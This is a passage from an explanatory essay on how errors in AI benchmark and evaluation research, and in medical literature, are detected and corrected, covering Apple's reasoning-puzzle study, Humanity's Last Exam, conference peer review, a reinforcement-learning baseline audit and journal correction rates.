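The models had to list every move, and one illegal move counted as failure. Reasoning models beat ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but beyond a certain size both scored about zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, scores began to collapse at seven or eight disks. The models also wrote out less reasoning when puzzles became too hard for them. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

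*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), a reply dated 10 June, blamed the experiments instead. Its first author was Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4, and its second was Alex Lawsen of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Its two main objections were that some of the river crossings were impossible and that the Hanoi solutions were too long for the models to write down.

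### The impossible river crossings

The first objection was correct. A two-seat boat can take at most three pairs across, and a three-seat boat at most five. Apple's puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat therefore had no solution, and every model was bound to score zero on them.

Shojaee and colleagues dropped these puzzles from a later version of the paper. They explained that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" from six pairs on, where the best boat has four seats. As with the MIT preprint, the stated reason leaves out the actual error, which was scoring models on impossible puzzles.

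The error had little effect on the main result, though. Most of the tested models were already failing at three pairs, a puzzle with an 11-move solution, and their first mistake came as early as move 4. Lawsen also claimed in the reply that models lost marks for correctly recognising that a puzzle was unsolvable, but gave no example of a model doing so.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles and running each ten times. Gemini had little trouble with the two-seat boat, so the failure at three pairs was probably a limit of the models Apple had tested. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and three seats.

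Their abstract emphasises that Gemini could solve puzzles with 100 pairs, which is less impressive than it sounds. The boat in those puzzles had four seats, so one pair can stay aboard and ferry the other pairs across one at a time. This takes 197 crossings but no searching, because nobody is ever separated from their own agent. The paper also mistakenly describes puzzles with a three-seat boat and more than five pairs as having a "broader solution space", although they have no solutions by the rule it gives a few pages earlier.

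### The Tower of Hanoi and the output limit

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens per puzzle in Apple's tests, and Opus and Lawsen put the limit for OpenAI's o3-mini at 100,000. They assumed that a move takes about five tokens and that the model had to write out the full sequence again at every step. The total would then be roughly

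5 × (2^N − 1)²,

and they calculated that the largest puzzle that would fit had seven or eight disks, which is just where accuracy collapsed.

The calculation is wrong even on its own assumptions. Seven disks would need 5 × 127² = 80,645 tokens, which is over 64,000, so the limit under the formula is six disks for Claude and R1 and seven for o3-mini. R1 nevertheless solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles.

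The assumption about repetition was wrong too. Apple's prompt asked for the complete list of moves in the final answer and whenever the model explored a possible solution, but not after every move. Writing the list once takes far less space:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens if the list is repeated at every move | Tokens if the list is written once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 80,645 | 635 |
| 8 | 255 | 325,125 | 1,275 |
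| 10 | 1,023 | 5.2 million | 5,115 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 335 million | 40,955 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 5.4 billion | 163,835 |

Even if each move takes ten tokens and the model writes the list of moves five times, eight disks need only 12,750 tokens. The objection holds for the largest puzzles, since a 15-disk solution can't fit within the token limit. In response, Shojaee and colleagues removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks.

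They also pointed out that the models made mistakes long before they could have reached the output limit. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. If the limit had caused the failures, the moves should have been correct up to the point where the text was cut off.

A better alternative explanation is that small slips add up. Suppose a model has the same small chance of a slip at every move and solves 95% of five-disk puzzles. It would then solve about 66% of eight-disk puzzles, 18% of ten-disk puzzles and almost none with 12 disks. So accuracy can fall steeply without a special barrier to reasoning. But with a constant slip rate, failures on eight-disk puzzles would come around move 120 on average. They came much earlier, so the models probably became less accurate per move as the stack grew.

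Two follow-up studies tested the output limit more directly. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time and see the result, and the collapse came even earlier. In their ordinary tests, with up to eight disks, no model reached the limit of 30,000 tokens, so the limit can't explain the failures. They ran each condition only once, so the exact thresholds are uncertain.

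The reply's remaining evidence was a different test. It asked several models for a program, in the language Lua, that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported "very high accuracy" without any figures. A footnote conceded that there were too few trials for a strong statistical test. The program is a textbook exercise, and a model can know the method without being able to carry it out by hand. Apple's researchers had found just this gap, because giving the models the algorithm hardly improved their results. (They later repeated this with a puzzle called Checker Jumping, but the algorithm they supplied there was a trial-and-error search, so following it was still hard.)

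Whether a model should have to do this by hand is a question of construct validity. According to The Decoder, Lawrence Chan of METR argued that a model that writes a working program has a functional understanding of the puzzle, and that it makes little sense to judge a model without its usual tools. Shojaee and colleagues compare their test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand to show that they understand the method. Rerunning the test cannot settle this disagreement. The collapse is well supported for the models of early 2025, but a few puzzles are weak evidence for "fundamental barriers".

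### A joke that readers took seriously

Lawsen soon explained that the reply was a joke, mostly written by Claude. Kellogg (2025) quotes him as saying he heard from a researcher who regularly had to review conference submissions of about the same quality. The reply he had "intended as obvious satire" was apparently indistinguishable from papers that people hoped to pass off as real.

The critique contained clues that it was unreliable. Its acknowledgements thank everyone who spotted mismatched parentheses in an earlier draft, and its reference to Apple's paper gives the arXiv number of DeepSeek's R1 report. But its point about the river-crossing puzzles was correct, and a reader who checked only that would have trusted the rest.

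Many readers trusted the reply. VentureBeat presented it as a new paper in the debate, and the linguist Sukhareva, in *On Illusion of Thinking*, complained that people were reposting it as a complete refutation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, noted that it was still circulating after Lawsen had owned up (Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*). Even the follow-up studies took it seriously. Four months later, Su and colleagues repeated its token formula, including the mistaken limit of seven or eight disks, in a paper where their own models stayed well below it.

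In November a machine-learning journal club in Austin discussed the reply as research from Anthropic. Shin's (2025) write-up, *The Illusion of Thinking*, has the same title as Apple's paper. Six days after publishing it, Shin added a dated correction, having heard about the joke from a colleague at Anthropic. Shin left the original discussion below the correction so readers can see what changed.

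Attention was no better a guide to accuracy on the other side of the dispute. In *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, thezvi reports that a post claiming Apple had "just proved" that reasoning models don't reason at all got 12 million views. Apple's researchers had not shown that. Marcus had already published a rebuttal of the token argument, which by his own count about 90,000 people had read.

The precision of the reply depends on how one divides it up. It made roughly four allegations against Apple's experiments:

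| Allegation | Verdict |
|---|---|
| River crossings with six or more pairs were impossible | Right |
| The output limit caused the Hanoi collapse | Wrong at eight disks, right for the largest puzzles |
| Models lost marks for recognising impossible puzzles | No evidence given |
| Models reason well once they can answer with a program | A different task, and no figures |

One of the four objections is valid, or two if the second is read generously. Marking the whole reply as right or wrong would hide either the errors or the valid objection.

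### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from many fields, each with a reference answer (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, noticed errors in the exam while testing one of its agents on the chemistry and biology questions.

It then investigated the questions that had no images. It used AI tools to compare the answers and their reasoning with published research, and human experts in the two fields also reviewed them. In July 2025 it reported that 29% of the answers, plus or minus 3.7 points, directly conflicted with evidence in the peer-reviewed literature.

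FutureHouse was probably mistaken in calling the 3.7 points a 95% margin. A margin that narrow would require a random sample of about 580 questions, nearly a quarter of the exam. A sample of about 150 would have a standard error of 3.7 points, which would make the 95% range roughly 22% to 36%.

The wording also became stronger as the finding spread. FutureHouse had found answers that conflicted with published evidence, but the title of its post called them "likely wrong", and the headline of The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* dropped the "likely" and added "or misleading". A published paper can be wrong, and the answers to some questions depend on how they are read. Metacelsus's forum comment, *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, gives the example of a question that asks for the rarest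 noble gas on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a few atoms. A chemist could object that it may not be a gas, or that atoms which vanish within milliseconds don't belong to the Earth's matter. The question's author could reply that it is in the noble-gas column of the periodic table.

FutureHouse blamed the errors on the question writers' incentives. The organisers wanted questions that the leading models got wrong, and a wrong answer key makes a model fail as reliably as a hard question does. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong key, and the models can answer 90% of the sound ones. Removing every question the models get right leaves 95 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, which raises the error rate from 5% to 34%. Human review should then remove some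 of the faulty questions, but according to The Decoder, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

The benchmark's team ran its own checks and had revised its preprint by 20 September. It reported that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers in a health-focused part of the exam. It said the rate would rise to 25% if one expert's disagreement were enough to count a question as flawed, a rule it considered close to FutureHouse's method.

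Such a rule can make a large difference. If three experts review each question and each wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers, at least one will reject about 14% of them, but a majority will reject fewer than 1%. But requiring a majority also misses more real errors. If each expert has an even chance of spotting an error, a majority vote will miss it half the time, while the single-dissenter rule will miss it only one time in eight. Since expert reviewers appear to have missed most of the faulty problems in FrontierMath, 18% could well be too low.

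The two figures put a rough upper limit on the share of FutureHouse's allegations that were right. If the questions were comparable and exactly 18% of the answers were wrong, at most 18 of every 29 allegations were right, or 62%. If 25% of the answers were wrong, the maximum is 86%. Both sides had an interest in the result, since FutureHouse's agent would look better if the answer key was at fault and the team was defending its own benchmark. But even by the team's lower figure of 18%, a model giving only correct answers would score about 82% on these questions, so the critique was right on the point that mattered most to anyone comparing high scores.

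FutureHouse released a smaller set of checked questions, which The Decoder calls "HLE Bio/Chem Gold". The full exam stayed the same size. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, 2026), published in *Nature* in January 2026, still describes 2,500 questions.

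## Formal peer review: what reviewers catch and what machine-learning conferences correct

Of the AI cases so far, only FrontierMath gives even a rough detection rate, because nobody knows how many errors the other claims contained. Medical journals avoided this problem by planting errors in manuscripts and counting how many their reviewers found. A typical reviewer found between a quarter and a third of the planted errors.

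Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest, has twice measured how often two committees agree about the same paper, but agreement does not show how well they find errors. Conferences generally have no procedure for correcting a flawed paper after accepting it.

### Errors planted in medical manuscripts

*Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers and asking them to sign their reports* (Godlee et al., 1998) describes an experiment with a paper that the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, was about to publish. The researchers introduced eight weaknesses into the paper and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 returned a report. On average, these reviewers commented on about two of the eight. *Peer review* (Smith, 1997), an editorial by the journal's editor at the time, reports that nobody found more than five and 16% found none.

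The experiment tested two reforms: hiding the authors' names from reviewers and making reviewers sign their reports. Neither significantly changed the number of weaknesses reviewers found.

In 1998, William Baxt and colleagues tested reviewers at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* with an invented manuscript containing ten major errors. Reviewers found about a third of these errors, and 68% of the reviewers didn't notice that the results didn't support the conclusions.

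In the largest experiment, Schroter, Black and colleagues (*What errors do peer reviewers detect?*, 2008) sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers over several months, each with nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of the major errors in each paper.

Some of these reviewers received training between the first and second papers. One group attended a full-day workshop, another got a package to study at home, and a control group got nothing (Schroter, Black and colleagues, *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, 2004). On the second paper, the workshop group found 2.96 major errors on average, the home-study group 3.14 and the control group 2.13. By the third paper, about six months later, the trained groups' lead had shrunk to roughly half an error and was no longer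 statistically significant. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review of biomedical journals* (2016) pooled four trials of training, mentoring and feedback, with 616 reviewers, and found no effect on the quality of reviews, though the estimate was fairly uncertain.

These counts probably understate what the reviewers noticed. In a letter to Times Higher Education, one participant in a *BMJ* experiment recalled listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more if the editors wanted them. A reviewer who has seen enough to reject a paper has little reason to continue. But this can't fully explain the low counts, because the reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. One of Godlee's five groups did not know it was in a study and did no better than the others, so the low counts weren't just due to reviewers knowing it was an exercise.

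A journal usually asks more than one person, which helps. If every error were equally easy to find and three reviewers worked independently, each with a 29% chance of spotting any given error, together they would find

1 − 0.71³ ≈ 64%.

Some errors are much easier to find than others, so reviewers tend to find the same ones. Suppose a reviewer has a 60% chance of spotting each of three easy errors and a 13% chance of spotting each of six hard ones. Each reviewer still finds an average of 2.58 of the nine errors, but three reviewers together find only about 54% of them.

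Reviewers were better at judging the papers than at listing their faults. Most recommended rejecting the first of Schroter's papers, even though the average reviewer missed more than six of its nine major errors. An editor who follows that advice keeps all nine out of the journal. But a reviewer needs to find only one or two of the nine to have reason to reject the paper, and reviewers have fewer chances to find such a reason in a paper with a single serious error.

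The medical papers were also fairly easy to check in one respect, because their errors were in the text, while many errors in AI evaluation are in code or data. A referee could have questioned the MIT preprint's perfect score, but would have had to open the dataset to find the duplicate questions. I therefore expect referees of AI papers to find a smaller share of the errors unless they also examine the code and data.

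### Two committees for the same paper

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS picked about 10% of the submissions at random and gave each to two committees that worked independently. They repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large. The results come from Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

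| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected if both had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | 49% | 51% |

If NeurIPS had run its review again with different people, about half of the accepted papers would have been different. Other conferences may be similar. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise in nine years of reviews at the ICLR conference. Its simulation of two committees with three reviewers each produced almost exactly the 23% disagreement rate that NeurIPS observed in 2021.

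These experiments measured agreement between committees, although people often cite them as proof that peer review doesn't catch errors. Cortes and Lawrence point out that if two committees both accepted papers according to the number of references, their decisions would be consistent but not correct. Two committees could also find every error and still disagree about which sound papers were interesting. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after adjusting for how generous each reviewer was, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that the other reviewers didn't share.

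In 2021 the organisers asked the people in charge of the disputed papers what had happened. They described the paper as borderline in 48% of their answers. Some of the other disagreements arose because one committee had noticed an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed.

The organisers planned to accept any paper that either committee wanted to accept, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. They rejected four papers for that reason, which gives a rough minimum for how often seriously flawed papers are accepted. If only one committee had reviewed each paper, about two of the four would have been among roughly 200 acceptances. At that 1% rate, about 23 of the 2,334 papers the conference accepted that year would have had a fatal flaw. The estimate is based on only four papers and leaves out every fatal flaw that both committees missed, so the true share could be many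 times higher.

The same experiment could give a better estimate if someone listed the errors each committee reported and counted how many were on both lists. The overlap would show roughly what share of the findable errors one committee finds. Both sets of reviews are public for the duplicated papers that NeurIPS accepted. The organisers published an overlap only for ethical concerns. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three were flagged by both. Whether a paper raises ethical concerns is more a matter of judgement than whether a proof is wrong, so the overlap for errors may be larger.

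The 2021 NeurIPS review form also suggests how much checking the conference expected. Reviewers rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A 3 meant "fairly confident," and its description included the sentence "Math/other details were not carefully checked." Only the description of a 5 said that the reviewer had checked the details carefully. NeurIPS received about 9,000 submissions that year, and Schaeffer and colleagues report over 27,000 for 2025. They add that referees are unpaid and have a few weeks at most, while finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters usually takes much longer.

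### What gets through

Some weaknesses are visible to anyone who reads the paper. For *Measuring what Matters*, an Oxford-led study, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts examine 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. All had passed review at one of six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, but only 16.0% "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results".

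How much a missing statistical test matters depends on the size of the benchmark and of the difference between scores. If one model gets 74% on 200 questions and another gets 70%, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points (treating the two scores as independent), so chance could easily produce the gap. On 5,000 questions, the standard error would be about 0.9 points, and the same gap would almost certainly be real. A paper without a test may therefore rank the models correctly, but readers have to work that out themselves.

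The experts also checked construct validity and found that only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its authors said it did. Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability being measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), restated this as around half of the benchmarks measuring abstract ideas without clearly defining them, which is a harsher criticism than the paper's.

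These percentages are approximate, because two experts coding the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The study also covers only papers that conferences accepted, so referees may be doing some good if error bars are even rarer in rejected papers. But referees can spot a missing error bar without access to code or data, so in most of these cases they either overlooked it or didn't think it worth insisting on.

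Leakage is harder to see. It occurs when information about the answers gets into the data used to build a model, through contamination or in other ways. In a survey published in 2023, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields that use machine learning, including medicine and political science. The count is a minimum because it includes only papers in which other researchers had already found leaks. Most of these papers used machine learning to predict something such as a disease or a civil war, and were not about the abilities of AI systems. But leakage inflates scores in the same way in both kinds of paper, and critics found these leaks after publication.

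### After a conference has accepted a paper

Journal editors can publish a correction or retract an article without the authors' consent. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the largest machine learning conferences generally have no one with this power. They also have no way to attach an erratum to a published paper or to make its authors withdraw it. ICLR allows public comments on papers, but few people see them and they don't amend the paper. A critic can write a new paper, and it may even win a conference prize, as did a 2021 study that questioned years of reported progress in one branch of the field. But no one has to add a note about the new paper to the old paper's page.

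Even award-winning papers have run into this. Two winners of Outstanding Paper awards at ICML, another leading conference, drew public objections from established researchers:

- "Privacy for Free" (2022) claimed that condensing a dataset makes it possible to train models that perform well and also protect privacy. Nicholas Carlini and two co-authors replied that the method gave no better privacy than a naive alternative and that a widely used older method beat it. They also argued that the proof assumed more than it proved.
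- "Learning-Rate-Free Learning by D-Adaptation" (2023) presented a method for training models without tuning a setting called the learning rate. Francesco Orabona objected that others had established its core contribution eight years earlier.

Only the first objection is that the results were wrong. The second is about credit, and Orabona is one of Schaeffer's co-authors, so their account comes from a party to the dispute. In both cases the critics published outside the conference, and readers of the original papers had to find the objections themselves.

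Finding out that a published result has been challenged can take some effort. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2014 paper, with nearly 14,000 citations, on Doc2Vec, a way of turning documents into numbers. Its second author has said publicly that the first author's results were not reproducible. Readers had to piece this together from comments scattered around the internet until two other researchers did so in a paper.

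Schaeffer and colleagues picked their examples to argue for a conference track devoted to critiques, so the examples can't show how often accepted papers are wrong. They also concede that critics make mistakes. One group that had disputed a paper's claims about resisting attacks later found errors in its own experiments and revised its criticism.

### An audit of reinforcement-learning papers

In 2025 three researchers audited a group of papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. A leading conference later accepted one of those papers, so we can compare how outsiders and the conference handled the same claim.

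The papers were about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives rewards that depend on its answers, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. To show that this works, researchers compare the trained model's score with a baseline, its score before training. If the baseline is too low, the improvement looks larger than it is.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven such papers, all popular on X. They compared each reported baseline with the model developer's official figure or with a standardised evaluation. In most of the papers the baseline was much too low, and in several the model's score after training was lower than the score others had measured before training. Likely causes include requiring some untrained models to answer in an unfamiliar format and scoring code that failed to recognise their answers. Training would then raise the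 score by teaching the model the format, even if it learned no mathematics.

The best example is Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Correct rewards raised its score by 28.8 points in the version that Chandak and colleagues quoted. Random rewards, which carry no information about whether an answer is right, raised it by 21.4. But Shao and colleagues had started from a baseline of about 49%, while the standardised evaluation gave the untrained model 64.3%:

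| What the training rewarded | Gain over a baseline of 49% | Score after training | Gain over a baseline of 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 77.8% | 13.5 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | 73.6% | 9.3 |
| Random answers | 21.4 | 70.4% | 6.1 |
| Any answer in the right format | 16.4 | 65.4% | 1.1 |

Measured against the lower baseline, random rewards produce 74% of the gain that correct rewards do, which the abstract describes as "nearly matching". Against the higher baseline, they produce 45%, and the apparent gain from just getting the format right falls from 16 points to about one.

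The last column mixes two test setups. A reader objected to this in the comments on *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, the version of the audit on the forum LessWrong, arguing that a better setup might add 15 points to every score, including those after training, which would leave the original gains intact. Chandak and colleagues agreed that all the models should be tested under one setup, but said that, as far as they knew, the original researchers had not released their trained models. They defended the narrower point that if changing the settings can raise the score as much as training does, it is unclear what the training has added. The reader had first taken the post to mean that the papers were probably wrong, but now took it to mean that they gave insufficient evidence for their conclusions, which seems about right to me.

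Later evidence mostly supports the audit. In July 2025, *Reasoning or Memorization?* repeated the experiment and found that the official chat template, a standard wrapper around each question, considerably lowered the untrained model's score. Most of the apparent gain from training only restored the score the model had without the template. Shao's own team similarly reported in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that putting meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4%, almost as much as training with random rewards.

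The Qwen model had also probably seen many of the MATH-500 problems before, which a correct baseline would not have revealed. Given the first 60% of a problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a model from Meta. On a new benchmark that it couldn't have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. But researchers still disagree about why random rewards help at all. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of this research, lists this contamination as one of three competing explanations and notes that one study found gains in models other than Qwen too.

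ICML accepted *Spurious Rewards* for its 2026 conference. The current abstract reports a gain of 29.1 points for correct rewards, up from 28.8 in the earlier version, and still reports 21.4 for random ones. Both gains are still measured from the low baseline. Accepting the paper was defensible, though. Shao and colleagues did measure these gains in their own setup, and they stress that the effect depends heavily on the model, since random rewards do little for the Llama and OLMo models. The referees may also have asked about the baseline and been satisfied with the answer. But people who read only the abstract will still see the figure that outsiders had questioned a year earlier.

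The outsiders compared numbers in the papers with numbers that other people had published. Any referee could have done this in an afternoon, without special access or a computer that could run the models. But the outsiders chose the papers because they were popular, so nobody knows how many less popular papers have the same fault.

ICLR did respond, by publishing a follow-up paper. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examines several of the surprising claims about reinforcement learning, including the claim that rewards needn't be accurate. It attributes the conflicting conclusions to differences in how well a model already suits the task. This is probably more useful than an erratum would have been, but it didn't appear until the following year, and readers of the earlier papers have to know it exists to benefit from it.

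## Biomedicine: how often reported errors are corrected

Unlike most machine learning conferences, biomedical journals can correct or retract a paper after publishing it. They can also issue an expression of concern, which warns readers that a paper may be unreliable. Biomedicine can therefore show how often errors get fixed when someone has the power to fix them.

In the larger groups of complaints that became public or that critics kept pressing, journals had still acted on only a fifth to a third of the papers when someone counted. The main exception is a journal that audited its own papers and acted on 78% of those with problems.

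### Papers reported in public and in private

From July to December 2012, Paul Brookes, a scientist at the University of Rochester, anonymously ran a blog called Science Fraud. Readers emailed him their suspicions about published papers. Most concerned western blots, images whose dark bands show how much of a protein a sample contains. The same band should not appear as the result of two different experiments. Brookes checked the images with forensic software and posted the problems he could confirm, which were in 274 papers.

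In January 2013 legal threats forced him to close the site. He was left with another 223 papers that had passed the same checks but never appeared on the blog. This gave him a comparison group that he hadn't planned. Brookes (2014), in *Internet publicity of data problems in the bioscience literature*, looked up what had happened to both groups by December 2013:

| | Discussed online | Reported only privately |
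|---|---|---|
| Papers | 274 | 223 |
| Retracted | 16 (5.8%) | 2 (0.9%) |
| Corrected | 47 (17.2%) | 5 (2.2%) |
| Either | 23% | 3.1% |
| Laboratories with at least one paper retracted or corrected | 28 of 75 (37%) | 6 of 62 (10%) |
| Average year of publication | 2007.5 | 2004.8 |

The people who emailed Brookes had also copied their complaints to journals, universities and funders, so in principle the two groups differed only in publicity.

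The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Papers from the same laboratory tend to have the same outcome, so it is safer to count laboratories than papers. Even by that count, the difference is fourfold and about four times its standard error. It is less certain that publicity caused the gap.

The private papers were almost three years older on average. This matters because the US Office of Research Integrity, which investigates misconduct in federally funded research, generally doesn't pursue allegations more than six years old, and some journals follow the same rule. If publication years followed a bell curve, about 59% of the public papers and 34% of the private ones were recent enough. Even if journals ignored every older paper, the age difference would lower the rate only from 23% to about 13%, still four times the 3.1% that Brookes found.

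Brookes also followed the private papers for less time, about a year compared with 12 to 18 months for the public ones, because he had received them between November 2012 and January 2013. A few extra months would probably not have changed much.

It is harder to rule out that the public allegations were stronger. Brookes writes that there was no selection bias, because he would eventually have posted all the papers. But in a post quoted in Retraction Watch's *Owner of Science Fraud site, suspended for legal threats, identifies himself* (2013), he said that he and his helpers had sorted the submissions so that "only the most egregious examples were posted". Many of the private papers arrived in November and December, when he was still posting, and he may well have put the worst cases first.

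Brookes also could not confirm that every journal had received the complaint. For some papers, he had only an anonymous correspondent's word for it. If some of those emails never arrived, part of the difference arose because some editors hadn't heard of the problems. Publicity would have contributed to that part by informing editors rather than by pressuring them.

The results also depend on Brookes alone, who ran the blog, checked the images and recorded the outcomes. He released only an anonymised dataset because a list of the papers could have exposed him to a libel suit. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of the website Retraction Watch, refereed the study and was reluctant to judge it without the underlying data, according to Retraction Watch's *Does publicly questioning papers lead to more corrections and retractions?* (2014). Another referee, whose report is on the PeerJ website, objected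 that many uncontrolled factors could have differed between the groups. Publicity probably increases corrections, but by less than a factor of seven.

The 23% figure for public complaints has better support. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós (2023), in *How do journals deal with problematic articles*, collected comments from PubPeer, a site where anyone can criticise a published paper anonymously. They classified 14,290 papers as drawing complaints of error or misconduct, and journals had published a notice about 21.5% of these. As the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP points out in its report on the study, some of the complaints were doubtless unfounded, and journals rarely announce that they have investigated a paper and cleared it.

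Some of those notices would have appeared without PubPeer. In a smaller study presented at the Peer Review Congress, editors had independently published three corrections and two expressions of concern. They had not known about the PubPeer comments on their articles, so posting a criticism publicly evidently does not ensure that the editor sees it.

### Decisions that take years

Brookes thought it possible but unlikely that the private papers would eventually catch up. A larger study shows how much difference time can make. Shivantha, Au and colleagues (2025), in *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*, emailed journals and publishers about 891 papers they considered untrustworthy, mostly because the data looked fabricated or statistically implausible. Unlike Brookes's correspondents, they were academics writing under their own names,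 and they wrote again if they had no reply after six months.

By April 2024 the journals had decided 263 cases (30%). They had retracted 152 papers, issued expressions of concern about 75, corrected 6 and cleared 30. Only 13% of the cases reached a decision within a year. The estimated median time to a decision, allowing for cases still open, was 38 months.

The date of the first email makes a large difference:

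| Year of first email | Papers | Retraction, expression of concern or correction | Cleared | Still pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 19 | 17 (89%) | 1 | 1 |
| 2020 | 62 | 44 (71%) | 2 | 16 |
| 2021 | 187 | 84 (45%) | 7 | 96 |
| 2022 | 351 | 70 (20%) | 8 | 273 |
| 2023 | 199 | 16 (8%) | 12 | 171 |

(The journals had also retracted both papers reported in 2017, and had decided none of the 71 reported in early 2024.)

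Journals had acted on most of the 2020 complaints but almost none of the 2023 complaints, so either year alone could be misleading. The team may have started with its clearest cases, and the large number of complaints in 2021 and 2022 may have slowed the editors down. But a correction rate means little unless one knows how long the critics waited. Brookes waited 18 months at most, and by then many investigations had probably barely begun.

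The 71% also suggests that persistent critics who are willing to give their names don't always need a public campaign. The comparison with Brookes is loose, though, because the studies here were mostly clinical, and editors may worry more about false data that could harm patients. The team had also published some of its examples, so the complaints weren't entirely private.

An official investigation also makes correction more likely. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós review earlier studies of papers whose faults an official body or a journal had already investigated. In those studies, 62% to 90% of the papers had received a notice. In one of them, journals had flagged 127 of 174 fraudulent papers (73%).

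Yet even a university can have trouble getting its own researchers' papers corrected. In 2021 the University of Maryland, Baltimore, told seven journals that its investigation had found duplicated, fabricated or falsified data in 11 papers from one of its laboratories. More than three years later, the journals had corrected three, retracted two and taken no apparent action on the other six, according to Retraction Watch's *A university's three-year battle to retract papers with fake data* (2024).

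### Fifty-eight letters to five leading journals

Image fraud can take a long time to investigate because editors have to ask for original data and hear the authors' side. An Oxford team led by the doctor and writer Ben Goldacre chose an error that editors could check against documents.

The outcomes of a clinical trial are the things that the researchers measure, such as deaths or blood pressure after six months. Researchers are supposed to specify them before the trial starts so that they can't pick the most flattering ones afterwards. Suppose a useless drug has 12 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking like a success. The chance that at least one does is

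1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%.

A developer that runs 12 benchmarks and announces only the best result gets the same kind of advantage.

CONSORT, a widely endorsed guideline for reporting trials, allows researchers to change their outcomes as long as the paper says so. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. CONSORT's own list named all five as endorsing the guideline. The team compared each paper with the trial's original plan (its protocol) or, if that wasn't public, with its entry in a trial registry. They found undeclared discrepancies in 58 trials and sent the journals a letter about each one:

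| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 20 | 0 | – |
| *The Lancet* | 20 | 16 | 150 days on average |
| *JAMA* | 11 | 0 | – |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | None (online) |
| *BMJ* | 2 | 2 | None (online) |

The journals published 23 of the 58 letters (40%), with a median delay of 99 days. The median is not very representative of any one journal, because some letters appeared online immediately and the rest appeared in *The Lancet* months later. *The Lancet* gives readers two weeks to submit a letter about a paper and took up to 257 days to print one.

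Publishing a letter doesn't correct the paper. Journals formally corrected only one of the 58 trials with misreported outcomes, and it was one of two such trials in the *BMJ*. *Annals* also amended a statement that had promised readers a protocol, after the company involved refused to provide it.

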